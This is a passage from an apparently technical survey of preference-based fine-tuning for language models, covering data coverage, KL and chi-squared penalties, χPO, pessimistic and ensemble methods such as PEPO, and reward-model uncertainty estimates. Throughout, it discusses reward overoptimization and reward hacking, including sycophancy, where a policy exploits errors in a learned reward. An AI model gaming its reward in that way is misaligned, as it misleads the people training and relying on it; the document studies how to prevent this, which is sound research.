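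The rewards also differ. A helicopter's recorded reward is the quantity that the designer wants to maximise, so more records make the estimate more accurate. Collecting more preference labels doesn't remove a bias that labelers share, such as the one behind sycophancy. Also, a response that labelers compared a thousand times with the same alternative has a high count, but those comparisons provide little information about how it compares with a third response.

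The constraint is also harder to enforce on a language model. In the helicopter experiments, the program computed the probabilities of nine actions in each state directly from the baseline, the similarity counts and the estimated values, so the constraint held in every state. A language model uses the same weights for every prompt, so a high coefficient on the licence question can't guarantee that the constraint holds for that question.

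Even perfect enforcement would guarantee only that the policy is not much worse than the reference. If the supervised model gives a confident but wrong answer about the licence, copying it preserves the mistake. In Laroche and colleagues' random environments, SPIBB with a weak baseline was too cautious on small datasets, and learning from the raw averages did better both on average and in its worst runs. Falling back on the reference policy is therefore best justified on prompts where that policy is already good and the data are thin, but a count of preference pairs can show only where the data are thin.

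When these methods help, they mostly improve the worst runs. In Simão and colleagues' helicopter test with 10,000 recorded steps, RaMDP averaged 3.16 and SPIBB, using a neural network trained to imitate the baseline, averaged 2.97. But 99% of runs scored above 2.15 with SPIBB, compared with only 0.23 for RaMDP. For a language model, the closest equivalent of the worst runs is the prompts it answers worst, so a test of coverage-weighted anchoring should report results on the prompts with the least data as well as the average over all prompts.

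## What theory says about coverage and divergence penalties

SPIBB is impractical for language models because it relies on counts of individual responses. Another body of theory avoids these counts. It shows that the amount of data an algorithm needs to learn a policy nearly as good as some comparison policy depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy.

### The concentrability coefficient

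Most of this theory treats a whole response to a prompt as a single decision, a setting that researchers call a contextual bandit. It usually also assumes that the reference policy produced the labelled responses. The concentrability coefficient of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$C^\pi=\mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B, which the reference policy gives 99% and 1% of the time. A policy that always gives A has a coefficient of $1/0.99=1.01$, a policy that gives each response half the time has a coefficient of $0.5\times0.5/0.99+0.5\times0.5/0.01=25.3$, and a policy that always gives B has a coefficient of 100. Only about 100 of 10,000 labelled responses drawn from the reference policy are B, so an estimate of B's quality is as noisy as one from a dataset a hundredth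 of the size. Some papers use the largest ratio of the policy's probability to the reference policy's instead of the average ratio. The largest ratio is 50 for the policy that gives each response half the time.

Let $Q(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy and $n$ the number of comparisons. Leaving out constants, an algorithm has a single-policy guarantee if, for every policy $\pi'$,

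$$Q(\pi')-Q(\hat\pi)\lesssim\sqrt{C^{\pi'}/n}.$$

An all-policy guarantee replaces $C^{\pi'}$ with $\max_\pi C^\pi$. If A is the better response, an algorithm with a single-policy guarantee needs about a hundredth of the data the all-policy bound requires. If B is better, the two bounds are the same. The single-policy guarantee also applies to the reference policy itself, whose coefficient is 1, so the learned policy can't be much worse than the reference, however poorly the data cover everything else.

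### How a KL penalty can fail

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, examined whether overoptimization is unavoidable when data are incomplete or whether existing algorithms use their data poorly. Their main example has one prompt and four responses. With $n=1{,}000$ comparisons, the reference policy gives a safe answer 50% of the time, a poor answer 49.9%, and each of two rare answers 0.05%. The safe answer is worth 0.5, the poor answer 0, one rare answer 1, and the other rare answer 0. The developer has two candidate reward models that disagree only about which rare answer is worth 1.

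There is about a 14% chance that no comparison includes either rare answer. Both reward models then fit the data equally well, and training may pick the wrong one. No algorithm could identify the good rare answer from these data, but a sensible one would still choose the safe answer, whose coefficient is only 2. With the wrong reward model, the optimal policy under a KL penalty with $\beta=0.05$ instead gives 96% of its probability to the worthless rare answer. The safe answer falls from 50% to 4%, although it is the better of the two answers labelers saw. Huang and colleagues note that DPO often does this in practice, lowering the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses.

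With a higher coefficient of $\beta=0.15$, the policy gives the safe answer 94% of the time and loses only 0.03 in true reward. But that coefficient may be too high for a prompt with good data. If two well-tested answers are equally likely under the reference policy and differ in reward by 0.1, the policy at $\beta=0.15$ chooses the better one only 66% of the time. Huang and colleagues prove that the KL-regularised policy loses a constant amount in their example whenever $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$, which is 0.072 here, and they extend the failure to every $\beta$ with a more elaborate construction.

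### What a chi-squared term changes

Their remedy is to add a second penalty, the chi-squared divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}-1\Big)^2\right],\qquad C^\pi=1+2D_{\chi^2}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Penalising chi-squared divergence therefore penalises poor coverage directly. For small changes, the penalty is close to KL. Raising a response's probability from 50% to 60% gives a penalty of 0.02 under either, while raising it from 1% to 50% gives 1.61 under KL and 12.1 under chi-squared. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in general terms, finding that KL regularisation is worse in the worst case but that the difference is small when policies stay near the reference.

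The method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), changes one line of DPO. For a preferred response $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_-\mid x)}\right).$$

χPO replaces each $\log z$, where $z$ is a probability ratio, with $z+\log z$, and clips the resulting difference to a fixed range. The added $z$ comes from the chi-squared term. The logarithm stays because DPO's derivation requires the optimal policy to give every response some probability, and a chi-squared penalty alone can reduce a probability to zero.

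With rewards between 0 and $R$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a response's probability by up to about $e^{R/\beta}$. Under the mixed penalty, the limit is about $1+R/\beta$. For $R=1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the limit is about 485 million under the KL penalty and about 21 under the mixed penalty.

The table gives the true reward lost on two prompts. The thin-data prompt is the four-answer example with the wrong reward model, and its loss is relative to always giving the safe answer. The other prompt has the two well-tested answers.

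| Penalty | Share of worthless rare answer | Loss, thin data | Loss, good data |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, $\beta=0.05$ | 96% | 0.478 | 0.012 |
| KL, $\beta=0.15$ | 2.6% | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| KL, 0.15 on thin data and 0.05 on good | 2.6% | 0.030 | 0.012 |
| KL plus chi-squared, $\beta=0.05$ | 0.5% | 0.003 | 0.026 |
| KL plus chi-squared, $\beta=0.03$ | 0.8% | 0.004 | 0.013 |

In this example, changing the shape of the penalty reduces the total loss more than varying its coefficient does. Even with no KL penalty on the well-tested prompt, the two losses would add up to about 0.03, compared with less than 0.02 for the mixed penalty with a uniform coefficient of 0.03.

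But the example favors χPO, because the reference policy almost never gives the overrated answer. The new penalty still has the same coefficient for every prompt and doesn't use the labels. Suppose that no labeler has seen the grazing-licence question and the reference policy gives one particular wrong answer half the time. Moving all the probability to that answer only doubles the answer's probability. At $\beta=0.05$ the mixed penalty for this move is 0.06, so a small error in the reward model is enough to cause it.

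### Why the chi-squared term works

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the average squared error in the estimated reward gap between two responses drawn from the reference policy. It shrinks roughly as $1/n$ with $n$ comparisons. When responses come from another policy $\pi$ with coverage coefficient $C^\pi$, the average error can grow to about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$. A chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to $C^\pi$, which eventually outpaces $\sqrt{C^\pi}$. With penalty weight $\beta$, a policy can therefore gain at most about $\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2/(4\beta)$ from reward errors after the penalty is subtracted. A KL penalty may grow only as the logarithm of $C^\pi$. If a policy always gives a response whose reference probability is one in a million, the possible error grows by a factor of 1,000, but the KL divergence is only 13.8.

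Huang and colleagues prove that the true reward then satisfies, up to constants,

$$Q(\pi')-Q(\hat\pi)\lesssim\varepsilon\sqrt{C^{\pi'}}+\beta C^{\pi'}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

The middle term is the loss from caution, and the last is the loss from remaining overoptimization. The best choice, $\beta=\varepsilon/\sqrt{C^{\pi'}}$, gives the single-policy guarantee. A developer who doesn't know $C^{\pi'}$ can set $\beta=\varepsilon$, but the bound then grows with $C^{\pi'}$ instead of its square root. Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best $\beta$ from data.

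The constants make the bound a poor guide to how many comparisons to collect. It contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 22,000 when rewards range over 5 units. This factor arises because labellers nearly always prefer the better response when the reward gap is large, so their choices give little information about the size of the gap. The proof also assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the labelled prompts have the same distribution as the prompts on which the policy will be judged. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a case where questions about grazing licences are rarer in the labelled data than in use.

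Without the Bradley–Terry assumption, preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. How good a response is then depends on its opponent, so the data must cover the opponents too. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm has a single-policy guarantee in this setting. They construct two problems in which the data cover a best policy well, with the largest ratio at most 2, but every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

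A chi-squared penalty also helps with the heavy-tailed errors that Kwa and colleagues studied. The policy in the earlier example gained about 150 in score with a KL divergence of only 0.003, but its chi-squared divergence is about five billion, so even a small penalty coefficient rules it out. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a family of penalties including chi-squared keeps score inflation bounded at any fixed divergence, for a broad class of tails that can be heavier than exponential.

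### Tests on summaries

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using a one-billion-parameter Pythia model as the reference policy and GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives win rates in percent against a baseline, averaged over three runs.

| $\beta$ | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
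| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

χPO is far more forgiving of a coefficient that is too small or a run that is too long. At the best setting for each method the difference is 0.7 points, well within the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1. The same $\beta$ also means a stronger penalty in χPO, which kept the policy much closer to the reference. The experiment is therefore good evidence of robustness, but it doesn't show that χPO beats a well-tuned KL penalty.

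### How much data the regularised objective needs

A separate line of work evaluates a policy by its true reward minus the penalty, $Q(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. The identity used to derive the optimal policy $\pi_\beta$ implies that any policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of it by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta)$. If $\hat\pi$ is optimised for estimated rewards with small errors of variance $v$ under $\pi_\beta$, this shortfall is about $v/(2\beta)$. The variance falls as $1/n$ with $n$ samples, so the number of samples needed to reduce the shortfall to $\epsilon$ is proportional to $1/\epsilon$, compared with $1/\epsilon^2$ for pure reward maximisation.

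This calculation is valid only for small errors, but the reward model can greatly overestimate poorly covered responses. Take A and B again, with reference probabilities of 99% and 1%, equal true rewards and $\beta=0.1$. If the reward model overrates B by 1, the policy gives B 99.6% of the time and falls short of the optimum by 0.46. If it underrates B by 1, the policy almost never gives B and falls short by only 0.001. Pessimistic methods use this asymmetry by deliberately estimating rewards low where they are uncertain.

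Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, obtained the $1/\epsilon$ rate with coverage of only the optimal policy. Their algorithm fits a reward model, subtracts from its estimates an amount that grows with their uncertainty, and applies the usual optimal-policy formula with a uniform $\beta$. They prove that when the reduced estimate never exceeds the true reward, the shortfall is at most the estimate's average squared error under the optimal policy, divided by $\beta$. The bound therefore excludes errors on responses that only worse policies would give. Earlier proofs of the same rate needed coverage of all policies.

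They also prove that every algorithm needs, on some problems, a number of samples proportional to at least

$$C^*\min\left\{\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon},\ \frac1{\epsilon^2}\right\},$$

where $C^*$ limits the largest ratio between the optimal and reference policies. Poor coverage therefore multiplies the data requirement, and no cleverer algorithm can avoid it.

Their upper bound measures coverage differently, by how far two candidate reward models that agree on the labelled data can disagree about the optimal policy's responses. Labels on similar responses can therefore count towards coverage. If labels on one response give no information about any other, the measure for a response is one divided by its frequency in the whole dataset, which is the prompt's frequency times the response's frequency for that prompt. For an answer that the reference policy gives half the time, the measure is 200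 if the prompt makes up one in 100 of the data and 20,000 if it makes up one in 10,000. Unlike the chi-squared penalty, pessimism of this kind reacts to a shortage of labels on a particular prompt.

Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, settled the simplest case almost completely. With $S$ prompts and $A$ responses to each, and no similarity between them to exploit, the smallest achievable worst-case shortfall is, up to logarithmic factors,

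$$\frac{SAC^*}{\beta n}\ \text{ if }\beta\gtrsim\sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}},\qquad \sqrt{\frac{SAC^*}{n}}\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

A pessimistic algorithm achieves both. With 100 prompts, 10 responses and $C^*=10$, the fast rate at $\beta=0.05$ begins only after about four million samples. The number of responses matters because the regularised optimum spreads its probability over all equally good responses. The algorithm therefore has to evaluate each one, whereas a pure reward maximiser needs to find only one.

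Pessimism is not strictly necessary, because with rewards between 0 and 1 a KL penalty already prevents the optimal policy from giving any response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times its probability under the reference policy. Ji and colleagues cite a bound for an algorithm without pessimism, in which this factor replaces the coverage coefficient. The factor is only 2.7 at $\beta=1$ but 485 million at $\beta=0.05$. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* proves that, under a KL penalty, a policy with a nearly optimal regularised value must also cover the optimal policy well, so data collected from it are useful for further training. For rewards between 0 and 1, a policy whose regularised value is within 0.1 of the optimum has a coverage coefficient of at most 1.9 at $\beta=1$, but this bound also grows exponentially as $\beta$ falls. The guarantee fails without a penalty, because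 a policy that always gives a slightly worse response is nearly optimal but never produces the best one.

### Other divergences and longer problems

The forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, averages over the reference policy's responses, so it mainly penalises making those responses unlikely. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave the first $1/\epsilon$ bounds for this penalty, again through pessimism. For a finite set of prompts and responses, the upper bound is proportional to $SA(C^*)^2/(\beta\epsilon)$, but the lower bound, $SA/(\beta\epsilon)$, doesn't include the coverage coefficient $C^*$. How much coverage matters here is therefore an open question. As with ordinary KL, the slower $1/\epsilon^2$ rate applies when the penalty is weak.

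Other researchers have extended the results to problems with many steps. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) covers algorithms that estimate the value of each action. *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026) reports that the best earlier bound for a finite set of states and actions grew as the seventh power of the number of steps. For 20 steps, that is a factor of 1.28 billion, which developers can avoid by treating a whole response as one action.

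Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied chi-squared and similar penalties, where the function that defines the divergence is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below some positive number $\alpha$. They showed that about $1/(\alpha\beta\epsilon)$ samples are enough for these penalties, with no condition on coverage and no pessimism. KL isn't strongly convex, because its curvature falls toward zero as the probability ratio grows.

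The reason is visible in the formula for the optimal policy. Under a pure chi-squared penalty, as long as no probability reaches zero,

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(1+\frac{r(x,y)-\bar r(x)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward under the reference policy. An error in a response's reward changes its probability only in proportion to its reference probability, so errors on rare responses do little harm. In the example where the reward model overrates B by 1, the policy now gives B 11% of the time instead of 99.6%, and the shortfall from the chi-squared optimum is 0.05.

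Zhao and colleagues checked this on small simulated problems and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They compared a uniform reference policy with one that put half of its probability on the digit 0 and spread the rest evenly. The gap between the two was considerable under KL until the sample became large, but it vanished quickly under the chi-squared penalty.

### Why these guarantees don't cover true reward

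A strong penalty makes the target easier to reach by moving it towards the reference policy. If $\beta$ is infinite, the reference policy is optimal, so an algorithm can reach the optimum with no data and no gain in reward. The absence of a coverage condition therefore doesn't mean that an algorithm can find good responses without data on them.

To recover a statement about true reward, suppose that $\hat\pi$ is within $\epsilon$ of the best regularised value. Then for every policy $\pi'$,

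$$Q(\pi')-Q(\hat\pi)\le\epsilon+\beta D(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $D$ is the divergence in the objective. To keep the last term below $\epsilon$ under a chi-squared penalty, $\beta$ must be at most $2\epsilon/(C^{\pi'}-1)$. Putting this into the sample requirement of $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ gives

$$n\approx\frac{C^{\pi'}-1}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

The number of samples required again depends on the coverage coefficient and follows the slow rate, in agreement with Huang and colleagues' bound. For the policy that always gives B, with a coverage coefficient of 100 and $\epsilon=0.05$, the number rises from 400 at $\beta=0.05$ to about 20,000 at the smaller $\beta$, ignoring constants.

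The regularised objective can also penalise differences that leave true reward unchanged. In the A and B example, both responses have the same true reward, but the policy that almost always gives B still falls short by 0.46, all of it from the divergence penalty. This shortfall is a real loss if $\beta$ reflects damage to abilities or variety, as $\beta_0$ did in the Gaussian model, and the regularised objective is then the right measure. If the penalty is there only to guard against reward errors, a fast rate for the regularised objective can give a developer false confidence.

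### When other models wrote the labelled responses

χPO's guarantee, like SPIBB's, assumes that the labelled responses came from the reference policy. Those in UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset, come from many models, including GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders can't compute. A ratio to the reference policy then no longer measures how well the data cover a response.

In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (February 2026), Barla, Nevali and colleagues replace the ratio with disagreement between models. Their method, PEPO, splits the preference data into separate parts and trains a policy on each with a slightly cautious version of DPO. It then corrects each policy's probabilities for that policy's average on the prompt, takes the lowest corrected probability for each response, and rescales the results to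 sum to 1.

Suppose two policies give three responses probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.05, 0.45), ignoring the correction. The minimums are (0.5, 0.05, 0.1), which rescale to (0.77, 0.08, 0.15). The response that both policies favour becomes more likely, and each of the others becomes less likely than under the policy that favours it. A program can't compute the rescaling over all possible texts, but it can draw a response from one policy and accept it with a probability equal to the response's minimum divided by its probability under that policy. In this example, it accepts 65% of draws on average. It needs more attempts when the policies disagree more, and Barla and colleagues suggest that a model could decline to answer if it reaches a limit on attempts.

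The combined policy is provably optimal for the lowest of the ensemble's reward estimates under a uniform KL penalty. Its guarantee depends on how well the distribution that produced the data covers a single comparison policy, and the algorithm needs neither that distribution nor the coverage coefficient as input. The guarantee is for the regularised objective, but one form of it has the same bound at any $\beta$, so a small $\beta$ also gives a guarantee for true reward.

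The proof covers only finite sets of prompts and responses in which labels on one response give no information about others, and its bound grows with the square of the number of responses. It also requires $\tfrac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ policies, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $\delta$ is the tolerated chance of failure. One prompt with two responses and $\delta=0.05$ already requires 16 policies, and 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000 would require about 7,600. The theory explains the design, but it doesn't explain why two or three policies were enough to stop performance from declining in the experiments. Using more made two of the models worse because each policy had less data.

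Barla and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions. At each method's best epoch, PEPO won 76.1% of comparisons with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, against 70.7% for χPO and 69.7% for DPO with an added supervised loss. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined. These gains are larger than those χPO showed over well-tuned DPO on summaries, but PEPO has to run every policy in the ensemble to produce a response. The large experiments also combined the policies one token at a time, an approximation that the proof doesn't cover. PEPO produces a sampling procedure, not a single trained network, so its result can't serve as the starting point for another stage of training.

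### Caution in the reward and caution in the coefficient

The pessimistic algorithms keep $\beta$ the same for every prompt and adapt only the reward estimate to the data. In the Gaussian model, shrinking the scores on a prompt was equivalent to raising its coefficient, but subtracting a penalty for uncertainty is not. If the reward model scores two answers about the grazing licence at 1 and 0, and the uncertainty about each is 0.8, subtraction gives 0.2 and −0.8. The gap is still 1, so the policy moves as far as before, whereas a higher $\beta(x)$ would have kept it closer to the reference policy.

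Ji and colleagues' algorithm avoids this problem because it gives every unlabelled response the same score, so on a prompt with no labels the learned policy is the reference policy. A neural reward model gives unlabelled responses different scores, and subtracting a similar amount from all of them gives no protection because the gaps between them barely change. PEPO can do better because its policies may disagree about the gap. If one policy scores the two answers at 1 and 0 and another scores them at 0 and 1, the minimum is 0 for both answers, and the combined policy stays at the reference. However, taking the minimum does not correct a mistake that every policy makes.

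## Estimating how well the data cover a prompt or response

Exact matches are rare in preference data, so a measure of coverage has to count similar examples in part. For instance, comparisons between answers about tenancies should count partly towards the coverage of an answer about a grazing licence. One way to decide how much they should count is to use the internal features of a reward model.

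### From counts to features

Before its final layer, a reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector of numbers, $\phi(x,y)$, often a few thousand long. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of these features and that labelers rate single responses. A standard formula from linear regression then measures how poorly the data determine the reward of a response:

$$u^2(x,y)=\phi^\top(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi,\qquad \Lambda=\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top.$$

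The sum runs over the labelled responses, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse finite. The result is small if many labelled responses have features that point in the same direction as $\phi$, and it can be as large as $\|\phi\|^2/\lambda$ if none do.

Counts are a special case. If every response has its own feature, equal to 1 for that response and 0 for all others, $\Lambda$ is a table of counts and the formula gives $1/(N+\lambda)$, or about $1/N$. Its square root is the $1/\sqrt N$ error from Soft-SPIBB's neural-network experiments. When responses share features, data on one response also count as evidence about the others. With 2,048 features and 50,000 labelled responses, the average of $u^2$ over those responses can't exceed $2{,}048/50{,}000=0.041$. With separate counts, a response would have to appear about 24 times to reach that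 value, but with shared features no response needs to repeat.

Preference data compare responses to the same prompt, so $\Lambda$ has to use the difference between the two responses' features. Suppose two responses have separate features, with 1,000 comparisons between them and $\lambda=1$. The comparisons reduce $u^2$ for the difference in reward from 2 to 0.001, but they reduce it for each response's own reward only from 1 to 0.5. More comparisons would not reduce the latter further, because they provide information only about the difference. The optimal policy also depends only on that difference, so a measure of uncertainty about each response's own reward would remain high even on a prompt where the data determine the difference precisely.

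*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tests how easily a response's advantage could change sign in GRPO, where the advantage $A_j$ is the response's reward relative to the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. The sign stays the same unless the reward model's final-layer weights change by at least $|A_j|/\|\phi_j-\bar\phi\|$, where $\phi_j$ is the response's feature vector and $\bar\phi$ is the group's average feature vector. The test allows equal changes in every direction, so it doesn't depend on which parts of feature space the labels cover. A Bayesian version would allow larger changes in directions that the data leave uncertain.

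All of these measures depend on the features. If a reward model gives nearly the same features to an answer that the licence survives the sale and an answer that it doesn't, labels on one will appear to cover the other. (Some methods that lower unsupported rewards look instead at next-token support or novelty.)

### Ensembles and Bayesian heads

*From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui et al., 2026) describes the usual distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which more data would reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. In preference data, much of that noise is disagreement among people. If ten reward models all predict that half of labelers will prefer answer A to answer B, more labels would change little. If five models predict 90% and five predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance of a single label, 0.25, now consists of 0.16 from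 differences between the models and 0.09 from disagreement among labelers. Only the differences between the models are a reason to collect more data or hold the policy closer to the reference.

Developers can estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty with an ensemble. They train several reward models on the same comparisons, with different random starting weights and sometimes different samples of the data, and compute the standard deviation of the models' scores for each response. Separate networks multiply the compute needed for training and scoring, which is why many researchers have the models share most of one network. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods, tests an ensemble of 20 small heads on one frozen network and another of eight sets of LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a network's layers. It also tests a substitute that needs less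 compute, a single DPO model that scores each response 20 times with different features switched off at random.

Because the Bradley–Terry model leaves a constant free, each member of an ensemble may have a different zero point for each prompt, and the minimum or median of their scores then has no clear meaning. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

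A Bayesian last layer needs only one trained reward model and the features of its training comparisons. It starts from a normal prior distribution over the final layer's weights and approximates the remaining uncertainty after training by a normal distribution around the trained weights, known as the Laplace approximation. The standard deviation of a response's score is $\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi}$, with

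$$H=\lambda I+\sum_i\sigma'(r_i^+-r_i^-)\,(\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-)(\phi_i^+-\phi_i^-)^\top,$$

where $+$ marks the preferred response, $-$ marks the rejected one and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve. Apart from the slope, this is the feature-based measure. The slope is 0.25 when the two scores are equal and 0.045 when they differ by 3, so predictable choices count for less. *RewardUQ* omits the slope to save computation, and so treats lopsided comparisons as more informative than they are.

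The method requires little computation. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) adds it to a finished reward model whose final layer has about 512 parameters, without changing training. However, it measures uncertainty only in that layer's weights, not in the features the layer receives. Laplace-LoRA extends the approximation to adapters throughout the network. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) explains that the variance of an output is $J(F+\lambda I)^{-1}J^\top$, where $J$ is the output's gradient with respect to the adapter weights and $F$ measures how tightly the data constrain those weights. Computing $J$ for every response takes more computation, and $F$ is so large that the method has to approximate it too. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites work in which reward models of this kind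 reduced overoptimization in best-of-$n$ sampling.

The prior pulls the weights towards zero in directions that the data don't determine, so the reward model already predicts smaller score gaps there. A developer who also raised $\beta(x)$ because of the same uncertainty would partly correct for it twice.

### How much reward models disagree

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured disagreement among ten reward models on the four parts of RewardBench, a set of prompts that each have a preferred and a rejected response. Scores ranged from 1 to 20. For each prompt, they calculated the variance across models in the preferred response's score and in the difference between the two responses' scores.

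| Prompts | Score: median variance | Difference: mean variance | Difference: median variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Hard chat | 4.53 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The models disagree least on chat when disagreement is measured by absolute scores, but most on chat when it is measured by the difference between the two responses' scores. If the models' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the variance of the difference would be twice that of a single score. The actual variance is only about 28% of that on chat and about 1% on reasoning, so most of the disagreement in absolute scores is irrelevant to the policy. A coefficient $\beta(x)$ based on absolute scores would hold the policy closer to the reference on reasoning than on chat, the reverse of what the differences suggest.

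The ten models are not fully independent, because they are ten linear heads on one frozen two-billion-parameter Gemma network. Banerjee and colleagues had first trained that network with a single head on about 50,000 comparisons. That stage took 51 hours on four graphics processors, while training the ten heads took seven hours, partly because it ran for half as many steps. The heads share every feature, so the measurement does not include uncertainty about the features.

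Low disagreement on reasoning also doesn't prove that the heads are right. If two solutions differ only in one wrong line, their features may be almost identical, and every head will then give a small gap between them, whether or not it scores the correct solution higher. Banerjee and colleagues use the variances to reshape the constraint on the policy, but the measurement alone doesn't show that disagreement predicts error.

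### Comparing the estimates

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) tests the four methods more directly, by checking whether confident judgments are correct. It trains reward models from general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork models, which are versions of Qwen3 already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. It uses training sets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and evaluates the reward models on RewardBench.

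They gave each response a score interval and counted a judgment as confident if the two intervals in a comparison didn't overlap. With $w$ for accuracy, $CT$ for the share of all comparisons that were confident and correct, and $CF$ for the share that were confident and wrong, the ranking score was

$$\frac{CT}{w+0.2(1-w)}-\frac{CF}{(1-w)+0.2w}.$$

No method was best in every setting. The starting model and its size mattered most. Starting from Skywork helped the Bayesian last layer and the ensemble of small heads most, since both depend on frozen features. Both did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout, which adapt the network itself, when started from general Qwen3 models. The Bayesian last layer scored highest in most settings but scored lower than the ensemble of small heads on UltraFeedback. Gains diminished as models got larger, which the authors attribute to overconfidence.

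Calibration means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The average mismatch was typically below 0.10, and the intervals' bounds typically missed by less than 0.04 on average. The measure for bounds penalises only intervals that are too narrow, so an interval from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The ranking score corrects for this by rewarding confidence.

The problem with absolute scores also affects the overlap test. In the earlier two-response example, with *RewardUQ*'s setting for the Bayesian method, the interval for each response would still extend 0.35 either side of its score after 1,000 comparisons. The judgment would count as confident only if the gap between the scores exceeded 0.71, although the standard deviation of that gap is 0.03. Using an interval for the gap might therefore change the ranking of methods. *RewardUQ* trained no policies with these estimates,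 so its comparison can't show which method would give the best $\beta(x)$.

### Estimates based on the spread of ratings

A reward model can also learn to output a variance along with each score. This needs no ensemble and adds almost no computation, but the variance mostly represents disagreement or noise in the labels. Comparisons alone barely identify the variance, because different combinations of score gap and noise can fit them equally well. For example, a score gap of 1 with no noise and a gap of 2 with a noise variance of 7.6 both imply that about 73% of labelers will choose the higher-scored response. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes designs that combine predicted variance with an ensemble, which estimates the epistemic uncertainty.

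Information about the labelers helps to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) multiplies the score gap between two responses by a reliability factor that depends on the labeler's background. With a gap of 1, a labeler with a factor of 2 picks the better response 88% of the time, and one with a factor of 0.5 does so 62% of the time. For small gaps, a comparison by the more reliable of these labelers provides about 16 times as much information. The method estimates the factors jointly with the reward and derives confidence intervals for the difference in reward between two responses. But it assumes that all labelers share one underlying reward, so it can't represent labelers who want different things.

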